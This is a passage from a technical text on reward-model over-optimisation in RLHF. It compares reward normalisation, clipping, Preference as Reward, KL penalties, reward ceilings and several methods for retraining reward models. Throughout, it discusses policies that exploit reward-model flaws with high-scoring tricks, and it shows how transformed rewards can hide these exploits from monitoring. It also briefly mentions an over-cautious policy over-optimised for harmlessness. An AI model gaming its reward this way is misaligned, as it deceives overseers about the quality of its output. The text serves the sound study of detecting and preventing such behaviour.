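where r is the raw score and the mean and standard deviation come from past scores. With δ = 0.3 and normally distributed scores, only about 24% of replies fall inside the limits. The other 76% receive either 0.3 or −0.3, so the reward does little more than separate replies above the average from those below it. No single reply can dominate the batch, but training also loses most of the information about which good replies are best.

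In their experiments, strict clipping kept training stable for a time. Looser limits let the policy change more and reach higher rewards later in training, but the researchers warn that higher rewards did not mean better replies. Even with δ = 0.3, the KL divergence and other training metrics kept rising, which they take as a sign that longer training would lead to pattern collapse. They therefore suggest combining a relaxed limit with other constraints on the policy.

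Clipping the advantages had a similar effect, but the limit was harder to tune. Some adjustments to the rewards, advantages and critic's loss interfered with one another when combined. Zheng and colleagues advise against mixing them, though their final recipe, PPO-max, clips both the normalised rewards and the critic's loss.

### Why a moving limit can fail

Fu and colleagues report much less favourable results for normalisation and clipping. They used PPO to train a two-billion-parameter policy on about 33,000 prompts and compared several transformations of the same reward. The table shows results after one pass through the prompts. The win rates are length-adjusted and measured against the fine-tuned model, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

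| Reward used in PPO | Win rate | Average reply length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Normalised with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped at one standard deviation from the running mean | 0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled with the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Preference as Reward (PAR) | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The fine-tuned model's replies had an average length of 899. Some replies from the policy trained on the raw score were meaningless. For example, one reply to a prompt asking for presentation slides about computer chips in aerospace just strung together technical-sounding words.

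The limits in the failed clipping method moved with the scores. Suppose the running mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the highest possible reward is 3. If the policy learns a behaviour that raises every score by 6 points, the running mean eventually reaches 8 and the limit rises to 9. The incentive to score above 8 is then as strong as the earlier incentive to score above 2, a problem that normalisation shares.

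Rescaling by the minimum and maximum probably helped because the range can only widen. If scores have ranged from −2 to 4, one extra point adds 0.17 to the reward. After a reply scores 10, one extra point adds only 0.08. This slows training as scores become more extreme, but how much it slows depends on a single outlier.

PPO-max trained on normalised and clipped rewards for 10,000 steps without collapsing. This is consistent with Fu and colleagues' result, because PPO-max also had a KL penalty and several other constraints, while Fu and colleagues used a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.005. A clipped reward seems to need some other limit on how far the policy can move.

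### A reward that levels off

PAR compares each of the policy's replies with a reference reply to the same prompt:

shaped reward = 1/(1 + exp(r_ref − r))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the shaped reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the policy's reply to the reference reply. It starts near 0.5, where it rises fastest, and cannot exceed 1. A reply that scores 2 points above the reference gets 0.88, and one that scores 8 points above gets 0.9997. Fu and colleagues average the result over ten reference replies by default, but a single one worked about as well.

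Subtracting the reference score also removes any constant that the reward model adds to all its scores for a prompt. Without the subtraction, if all the replies to a prompt scored around 6, their scores would fall on the flat part of the curve, and the policy would learn little from them. Fu and colleagues found that the same curve did substantially worse without the subtraction.

The earlier GRPO example shows the effect on a batch most clearly. Seven ordinary replies scored between 0.5 and 1.5, and an eighth scored 9 by using a trick. Suppose the reference reply scores 1.

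| Raw score | Advantage from raw scores | Advantage from shaped rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −0.56 | −0.99 |
| 1.0 | −0.37 | −0.33 |
| 1.5 | −0.19 | +0.32 |
| 9.0 | +2.62 | +2.34 |

Shaping restores much of the difference between good and bad ordinary replies, and training again encourages the best of them. But the trick still has by far the largest advantage. This fits Fu and colleagues' finding that PAR helps less with GRPO than with PPO. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on the raw score, its win rate fell from about 68% to 52% late in training. With PAR, the win rate also fell, but by less, ending near 62%.

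Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit in PPO to the critic, which learns more easily when rewards stay between 0 and 1. With raw scores, their nine-billion-parameter policy over-optimised between steps 1,500 and 2,500, then its raw score collapsed and its win rate fell to zero. With PAR, the same policy remained stable. They also prove that the variance of the critic's targets can't exceed 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on later rewards. At their setting of γ = 0.999, this limit is one million, which is too loose to be very informative about a real run. A simpler and stronger argument is that the shaped reward, before the KL penalty, lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 0.25.

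PAR also strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. With β = 0.005, a raw gain of 8 points offsets the penalty for 1,600 nats of divergence. Under PAR, a reward that starts at 0.5 can rise by at most 0.5, which offsets the penalty for only 100 nats. Some of PAR's advantage may therefore come from a tighter KL constraint, which a larger β could provide without reward shaping.

The comparison in the table also used the last checkpoint of every run, which favours methods that degrade less when trained too long. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is a longer period in which both the reward and the win rate are high, so the exact stopping point matters less. The benefit was less evident on Qwen3-4B, which was stable without shaping.

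### What the transformed reward hides

Each of these transformations can hide a score shift from anyone who monitors only the reward used in training. In the table below, every reply scores the stated number of points above its reference reply. The normalised column assumes that the running mean has caught up with the shift, and the last column uses a fixed ceiling 3 points above the reference.

| Raw score above reference | Normalised reward | PAR | Reward with a ceiling, relative to the reference |
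| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.98 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.00 | 3 |

The normalised reward shows none of the shift. PAR and the ceiling show its beginning but hardly distinguish a rise of 4 points from one of 8. Fu and colleagues recommend stopping when the PAR reward levels off, because win rates in their experiments were still high around that point. That rule is useful, but if training continues, only the raw scores can show whether the policy is still moving further from the reference range.

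Their data also suggest where to place an alarm. The reward model's estimated preference for the policy's replies matched the judge's win rate up to an estimated preference of about 0.8, and less closely beyond that. A preference of 0.8 corresponds to a raw score log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4 points above the reference reply's. The exact threshold applies only to their reward model, which agreed with about 70% of held-out comparisons. Other teams can find their own threshold by plotting estimated preferences against win rates from an outside judge.

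### Conflicting results on the KL penalty

Published advice on the KL coefficient β differs by a factor of at least 50. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary, whereas Zheng and colleagues used 0.05 and considered the penalty critical for stability.

One way to compare these values is to calculate the best policy's KL divergence from the initial policy under each penalty. If the initial policy's scores on a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, this divergence is 1/(2β²).

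| β | KL divergence of the best policy | What researchers found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 500,000 nats | Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary |
| 0.01 | 5,000 nats | Fu and colleagues found a higher reward but a lower win rate than at 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 200 nats | Zheng and colleagues could train for longer; Lin and colleagues got their highest reward, and collapse below this value |
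| 0.1 | 50 nats | Fu and colleagues found a lower reward but a better win rate than at 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 5.6 nats | Lin and colleagues avoided collapse but got a lower reward than at 0.05 |

At a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty is almost irrelevant, since a divergence of 100 nats lowers the reward by only 0.1 points. Bai and colleagues' experience shows that a run can make progress with hardly any penalty. A larger penalty might still have helped, because their split-data test showed signs of the over-optimisation that a penalty is meant to limit.

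The studies also looked for different failures. Lin and colleagues tried to prevent sudden collapses, which cut training short when the coefficient was below 0.05, while Zheng and colleagues were mainly concerned with pattern collapse. A penalty can be needed to keep the replies good even when the reward curve would stay smooth without it.

Model size may also be a reason, because Bai and colleagues found small policies harder to stabilise, and their largest policy was much larger than those of the other two teams. However, size can't explain everything, because Bai and colleagues' smallest policies were smaller than the other teams' and improved at 0.001.

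The same β can also have very different effects depending on the scale of the rewards and the length of the replies. If training clips normalised rewards to between −0.3 and 0.3, the rewards for two replies can differ by at most 0.6, so with β = 0.05, no improvement in reward can offset more than 12 extra nats of KL. Length matters because the penalty adds up over tokens. If each token contributes 0.1 nats, the penalty at β = 0.05 is 2 points for a 400-token reply but only 0.16 points for a 32-token reply, the longest that Bai and colleagues allowed in their split-data test.

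No study has varied all these factors together, so there is no general answer to how large β should be. A team can compare the penalty with the reward in its own run by dividing the average penalty per reply by the average gain in the reward used for training. If the ratio is 1%, the penalty probably has no effect. If it is close to 100%, the policy is gaining almost nothing overall from further movement. In Zheng and colleagues' results, weaker penalties consistently gave higher rewards and larger departures from the initial policy, so a few short runs at different values of β can show which way to adjust it.

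Besides using a larger KL penalty, one can hold the policy near its starting point by measuring PPO's probability ratio against the reference model instead of the policy that generated the latest batch. When Zheng and colleagues combined this with the KL penalty, training became more stable but the final policy was worse. Changing PPO's ordinary clipping limit had little effect and did not provide the stability of a KL penalty.

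A KL penalty strong enough to prevent collapse may still not protect the model's other abilities. Lin and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and found that larger ones only partly reduced the loss of abilities such as translation, and that weight averaging was much more effective.

### Reward ceilings and constrained training

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, whatever its scores, while a reward ceiling limits the scores directly. Fu and colleagues tested a simple version that lowers any raw score above a fixed ceiling to the ceiling. With a ceiling of 5, replies that score 5 and 9 both receive a reward of 5. Lower ceilings reduced the raw score and improved the win rate, much as a larger KL coefficient did.

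This ceiling stays fixed when the scores shift, unlike a limit that follows the running mean. Once every reply scores above it, all replies get the same reward, and any KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model. A natural choice for the ceiling is a high percentile of the reference scores within each category of prompt, such as the 95th or 99th. But a trick can still get a higher reward than an honest reply. With a ceiling of 5, a trick that scores 9 gets a reward of 5, which is more than an honest reply that scores 3.

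In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) set a target for the average score instead. They studied rewards that combine several reward models, each covering a different aspect of quality. Each model has a threshold beyond which a higher score no longer means better text, and these thresholds depend on how strongly the models' scores are correlated. Their method keeps each score within its useful range by adjusting the models' weights during training.

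In simplified form, the weight μ of a reward model changes after each batch:

μ ← μ + step size × (target − average score)

The weight on each score, called a Lagrange multiplier, grows while the average score is below its target, so training pushes the policy harder to raise that score. The weight shrinks while the average is above the target, and if the weight becomes negative, training pushes the policy to lower the score. The rest of the objective keeps the policy close to the initial one.

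Anthropic's over-cautious policy, which was over-optimised for harmlessness but not for helpfulness, shows why separate targets could help. A single weight on the whole reward could slow optimisation for harmlessness only by also slowing it for helpfulness. With separate targets, training could stop rewarding further gains in harmlessness while still rewarding helpfulness.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a reward model based on a language model and changed how the weights are kept between −1 and 1. The original method used the tanh function, which flattens out near those limits. If the underlying value climbs to 3 and then falls to 2, the weight drops only from 0.995 to 0.96, so it stays high for too long after the score reaches its target. The 2025 paper instead clipped the weight at −1 and 1 so that it responds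 at once.

To find the reward thresholds, Moskovitz and colleagues trained policies without a KL penalty and compared the reward model's scores with those of a gold reward model. This requires letting at least one run continue past its best point and having a reliable way to recognise that point. They also propose a method that searches for the thresholds within a single run, which avoids the need for these preliminary runs but still requires a measure of quality separate from the reward.

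A target for the average reward also doesn't constrain individual replies. If 95% of replies score 2.7 and 5% use a trick that scores 8.7, the average is exactly 3.0, which satisfies a target of 3.0. A ceiling on each reply's reward would at least limit the reward for using the trick, so the two methods work better together than either does alone.

Ceilings and targets are also specific to one reward model. Raw scores have no fixed zero, so a score of 3.0 from a retrained reward model can mean something different. Engineers therefore have to reset the ceiling and target using new reference scores.

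## Retraining the reward model on the policy's current output

Going back to a checkpoint or changing a training setting does not correct the reward model's mistakes. Retraining the reward model can correct some of them if the new training uses the policy's current replies. The most direct way is to have people compare those replies. Newer methods try to avoid the expense of new comparisons by combining the old ones with unlabelled replies from the current policy.

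### New comparisons from people

Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models in a loop that they call iterated online RLHF:

1. Train the best possible policy against the current reward model.
2. Have crowdworkers talk with that policy and choose between its replies.
3. Mix the new comparisons with the existing ones and train a new reward model.
4. Train a new policy against the new reward model, then repeat.

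The policy has learned to write high-scoring replies, so the new comparisons add examples at the upper end of the score range, where the reward model had few. The old comparisons are still useful, because a reward model trained only on polished replies might never learn to recognise bad ones.

The loop ran for about five weeks, with new models roughly every week, and produced 22,000 comparisons. That is about 4,400 a week, or 1,100 conversations with the typical four comparisons each. All the comparisons concerned helpfulness, so the loop added no evidence about harmlessness, where an earlier policy's scores had reached the upper tail of the comparison data.

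Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to earlier ones, but the new policies were also trained with about 20% more comparisons and better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment on helpfulness, training two 52-billion-parameter policies in the same way on equal amounts of data. They trained one policy's reward model on about 44,000 "base" comparisons, which came from the model they had before any preference training. They trained the other's on about 15,000 base comparisons, 15,000 from the online loop, and 15,000 from rejection sampling (also called best-of-n sampling), usually with 16 replies per prompt. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

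So the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the online loop, because rejection sampling supplied as much of the mixture as the loop did. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their crowdworkers improved as the project went on, so the later comparisons may have had better labels.

Their final reward model, trained on all three kinds of data, agreed with crowdworkers on held-out comparisons 74% of the time for base data, 70% for rejection-sampling data and 67% for data from the online loop. They conclude that better replies are harder to tell apart. If the model were perfectly calibrated and every pair in a set had the same score gap, these accuracies would correspond to gaps of about 1.05, 0.85 and 0.71 points.

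The lower accuracy on online data doesn't mean that retraining failed, because all three figures come from the new model. Testing that would require comparing it with an older reward model on the same online pairs. The labels also limit how high accuracy can go, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

Reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies less varied, so crowdworkers may end up choosing between two versions of the same answer. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest level of preference, so labelling near-identical replies would waste effort. To partly address this, they collected data from several snapshots of the policy at once, taken from different points in training and different rounds of the loop.

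New comparisons also help less if the reward model is too simple. In the earlier example, the reward model was a straight line and quality peaked at 200 words. Training that model on an equal mixture of comparisons at 100 and 300 words would give a flat line, with no preference about length. A reward model that could fit a curve would learn from the same mixture that quality peaks in between.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

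*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the source of the covariate-shift argument, proposes a correction that needs no new labels or replies. It retrains the reward model on the original comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. For a prompt x with replies A and B, the weight is

w = [π(A|x) × π(B|x)] / [π₁(A|x) × π₁(B|x)]

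where π is the current policy and π₁ is the initial policy that wrote the replies. The probability that a person prefers A to B doesn't appear, because it is the same under both policies and cancels. If the current policy is three times as likely as the initial one to write A and twice as likely to write B, the pair counts six times. With unlimited data, minimising the weighted loss gives the reward model that fits best on the current policy's replies.

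With limited data, a few pairs can dominate the weighted average. If every token in a pair of 50-token replies has become 10% more likely, the pair's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. If the other 9,999 pairs each have a weight of 1, the weighted average is about as noisy as an average over three pairs. The paper's error bound also grows in proportion to the largest weight, and it shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons. Reweighting also can't help with a kind of reply that is missing from the dataset.

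To reduce this noise, the researchers cap each weight at 10 and then raise it to the power 0.001, which makes the weights nearly equal. The largest possible weight becomes 10^0.001, or 1.002, and a pair that has become e⁵⁰ times less likely still has a weight of 0.95.

The researchers used a gold reward model with eight billion parameters to label the comparisons and evaluate the final policies. They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. Each time, they reset the critic and the optimiser state, and made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. The table shows win rates against reference replies, with the corrected method measured after two retrainings.

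| Task and model | Fixed reward model | Corrected reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO) | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Instructions, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large, but the reweighting may not cause most of them. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, the win rate was 59.6% for ordinary PPO, 67.5% with only the KL reference moved, and 71.7% with the full method. Moving the reference accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. Retraining alone, without the weights, could explain some of the rest, because a second reward model may not reward the same exploits as the first. The comparison of components doesn't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, which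 would have tested this. Stronger weights, with powers up to 0.03, gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3% with no clear trend.

Each retraining took 52 minutes, and the method increased total training time by only 19%. But it requires the probability of every training reply under the policy that wrote it, which teams often can't compute for public datasets with replies from many models.

### Separating replies that score alike

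As PPO changes the policy, a reward model's scores for different replies to the same prompt can move closer together. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, try to restore the separation with a method called MetaRM. For k replies to one prompt, they measure separation as

J = (2/k²) × sum over all pairs of σ(|difference in score|)

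where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so J is larger when the scores are further apart. Each training step then has two parts. The first makes a temporary copy of the reward model's weights θ and moves it in the direction that increases J on the current policy's replies:

θ′ = θ + η × gradient of J

The second step computes the ordinary comparison loss on the original human-labelled pairs using θ′, then applies the resulting gradient to the original weights θ and discards θ′. This is meant to produce a reward model that still fits people's choices after an update that pushes it to separate the new replies.

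Dou and colleagues argue that MetaRM learns more from old pairs that also help to separate the new replies. This is hard to reconcile with the comparison loss, whose gradient shrinks as a pair becomes easier. If pushing the new replies' scores apart also widens the gap in an old pair in the right direction, that pair should usually have less effect on the update. The results support MetaRM better than this explanation does.

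Llama 2 7B was trained for several rounds, and each round's policy generated the unlabelled replies used to train the next reward model. People compared the policies with the fine-tuned model on 100 prompts per task. The table shows how often they preferred the trained policy.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 63% | 65% | 57% |
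| 3 | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| 4 | 68% | 65% | 77% |
| 5 | – | – | 69% |

The best round won 58% of harmlessness comparisons against ordinary PPO and lost 18%. It won 67% and lost 5% on helpfulness, and won 54% and lost 27% on summaries. With 100 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of four or five points, so choosing the best round makes the method look slightly better than it is. The final decline is small, but GPT-4's judgements also show it on all three tasks, which suggests that old comparisons can be reused for only a limited number of rounds.

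J doesn't depend on which reply is better, so a reward model can increase it just as well by giving the worse reply a higher score. The scores may also have moved closer together because the replies became more alike, in which case a wider spread isn't an improvement. Only the original comparisons influence which reply scores higher, and they may not cover the policy's new behavior.

### Making new replies resemble old ones

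*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, a method that changes how the reward model represents text. It uses human-labelled pairs from one source and unlabelled replies from another. An extra output head learns to measure the distance between the internal representations of the two sets. The language model inside the reward model learns to reduce that distance, while the usual comparison loss teaches it to separate chosen replies from rejected ones. If the two sets have similar representations, what the model learned from the labelled pairs should carry over to the unlabelled replies.

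Most of the experiments concern changes of language or writing style. For example, DIAL raised the average accuracy of a reward model trained on English comparisons from 62.1% to 66.1% on Korean, Thai and Chinese ones. One experiment tested a changing policy, and Wu and Choudhury adapted the reward model to the policy's latest replies after each pass of PPO. The policy had to answer some prompts and refuse others, depending on whether they were harmful. Across three seeds, it improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than a policy trained with a fixed reward model. This is encouraging, but choosing whether to answer or refuse is much simpler than judging open-ended replies.

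Wu and Choudhury warn that the model can match the two sets incorrectly. Suppose the labelled task is to pick the vegetable from a group of fruit, and the unlabelled task is to pick the fruit from a group of vegetables. The model could learn to represent fruit and vegetables alike while still following the rule "not fruit", which gives the wrong answer on the second task. The training can also be unstable because it is adversarial, with the extra head and the language model working against each other.

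In RLHF, DIAL carries a further risk if the policy's replies are mostly bad. People chose half the replies in the labelled pairs, so matching the policy's replies with those pairs could make many bad replies resemble good ones. DIAL also removes the differences that would reveal unfamiliar replies, so a distance measure such as the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability should use a separate model that DIAL hasn't changed.

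### Using the policy's hidden states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model after every policy update. R2M gives the reward model the policy's last-layer hidden states, the internal numbers from which the policy predicts its next token. An attention layer selects information from these states and combines it with the reward model's own representation of the reply. At first, the score depends entirely on that representation, but the hidden states gain influence over the run. Only the attention layer and the final scoring layer change, so the updates take little time or memory.

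The labels for these updates come from the reward model itself. It treats the highest-scoring reply in each group as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. A second loss term encourages the model to distinguish more sharply between replies in the same group.

Huang and colleagues compared R2M with the same training methods using a frozen reward model. With GRPO on Llama 3 8B, R2M raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 29.5% to 35.6%. On summaries with Pythia 2.8B, the win rate rose from 75.2% to 81.0%. The hidden states seem to matter, because a simpler method that updated only the scoring layer, using the reward model's own labels, improved results less on the chat benchmark, reaching 32.0%. On summaries it reached 67.0%, which was worse than leaving the reward model frozen.

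R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out labelled comparisons from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%, so training without new labels can bring out useful information the policy and reward model already contain. But these test comparisons didn't come from the trained policy. Self-generated labels can also reinforce a mistake, because if the reward model already scores an invented answer above an honest one, the update uses the invented answer as the preferred reply.

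The second loss term standardises the scores in each group before measuring how unequal they are, so doubling every gap between scores does not change the term. It is lowest when one reply scores far above the others and the rest score about the same. A reply that exploits a new flaw in the reward model produces the same pattern, so a long upper tail within a group is a weaker warning sign under R2M.

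### Rebuilding the baseline

A retrained reward model scores replies on a new scale. Its zero point is arbitrary, both overall and for each prompt, and its scores may be more or less spread out than the old model's. The table shows an invented example in which two reward models score the same replies.

| | Old reward model | New reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of the reference scores | 1.2 | −0.5 |
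| Standard deviation of the reference scores | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean score of the policy's replies | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Mean shift, in standard deviations | 1.8 | 0.8 |

If a training log joined the two reward curves, the average would drop from 3.0 to 1.1 at the changeover. This would look like training collapse, although the policy hasn't changed. To compare reward models on one chart, Bai and colleagues added an offset to each so that all had the same mean on the test data. This aligns the averages but not the spread, so a one-point increase can still mean different things for different reward models.

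Before training resumes, engineers need to update everything that depends on the old scale:

- **Reference scores:** Rescore the same held-out replies with the new reward model, and recalculate the percentiles for each category.
- **Alarm thresholds:** Repeat the random splits of the reference scores, and look again for the point where scores stop matching an outside judgement.
- **Critic:** Train it on the new rewards before updating the policy. In the example, a critic that still predicted 3.0 would give the average reply an advantage of −1.9.
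- **Reward statistics:** Recompute any running mean and standard deviation, along with reward ceilings and targets.
- **KL coefficient:** Adjust it to the new spread, as after any other rescaling of the reward.

The critic also limits how often retraining the reward model is worthwhile. In the off-policy correction experiments, the critic's loss stayed high for the first 20,000 samples after a reset, and retraining every 10,000 samples gave significantly worse results than retraining every 100,000. Alarms based on the critic's loss should allow for this initial period of high loss.

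If people labelled the policy's new replies, held-out pairs from those comparisons belong in the reference set, because the reward model has now been trained on human comparisons of similar replies. The original pairs should stay as a separate reference, to show how far the policy has moved since the start. If nobody labelled the new replies, adding them to the reference set would hide the score shift without providing any new evidence that the scores are right.

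R2M's scale can change at every step, and its score for a fixed reply also depends on the current policy's hidden states, so its scores are hard to compare over time. A frozen copy of the original reward model, used only for monitoring, solves this problem but keeps the original model's mistakes. Huang and colleagues report that R2M gives higher scores than the frozen model, but this alone isn't evidence of better replies.

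Engineers need labels for some of the current policy's replies to check whether retraining worked. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)*, a text on the theory of deep learning, defines the reward model's generalisation gap as the difference between how well it predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimised policy's replies. Accuracy on old held-out pairs can't measure this gap. For instance, MetaRM's accuracy on such pairs was about the same as an ordinary reward model's in every round, even as the policies improved.

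A few hundred new comparisons are enough for a rough test of the retrained reward model, even if the retraining method uses no new labels. With 500 pairs and an accuracy of about 67%, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. The old and retrained models should score the same pairs, and people should also read the replies with the most extreme scores. If the retrained model is no more accurate than the old one on these pairs, a smaller score shift after retraining may reflect only a change in the scale of the scores.
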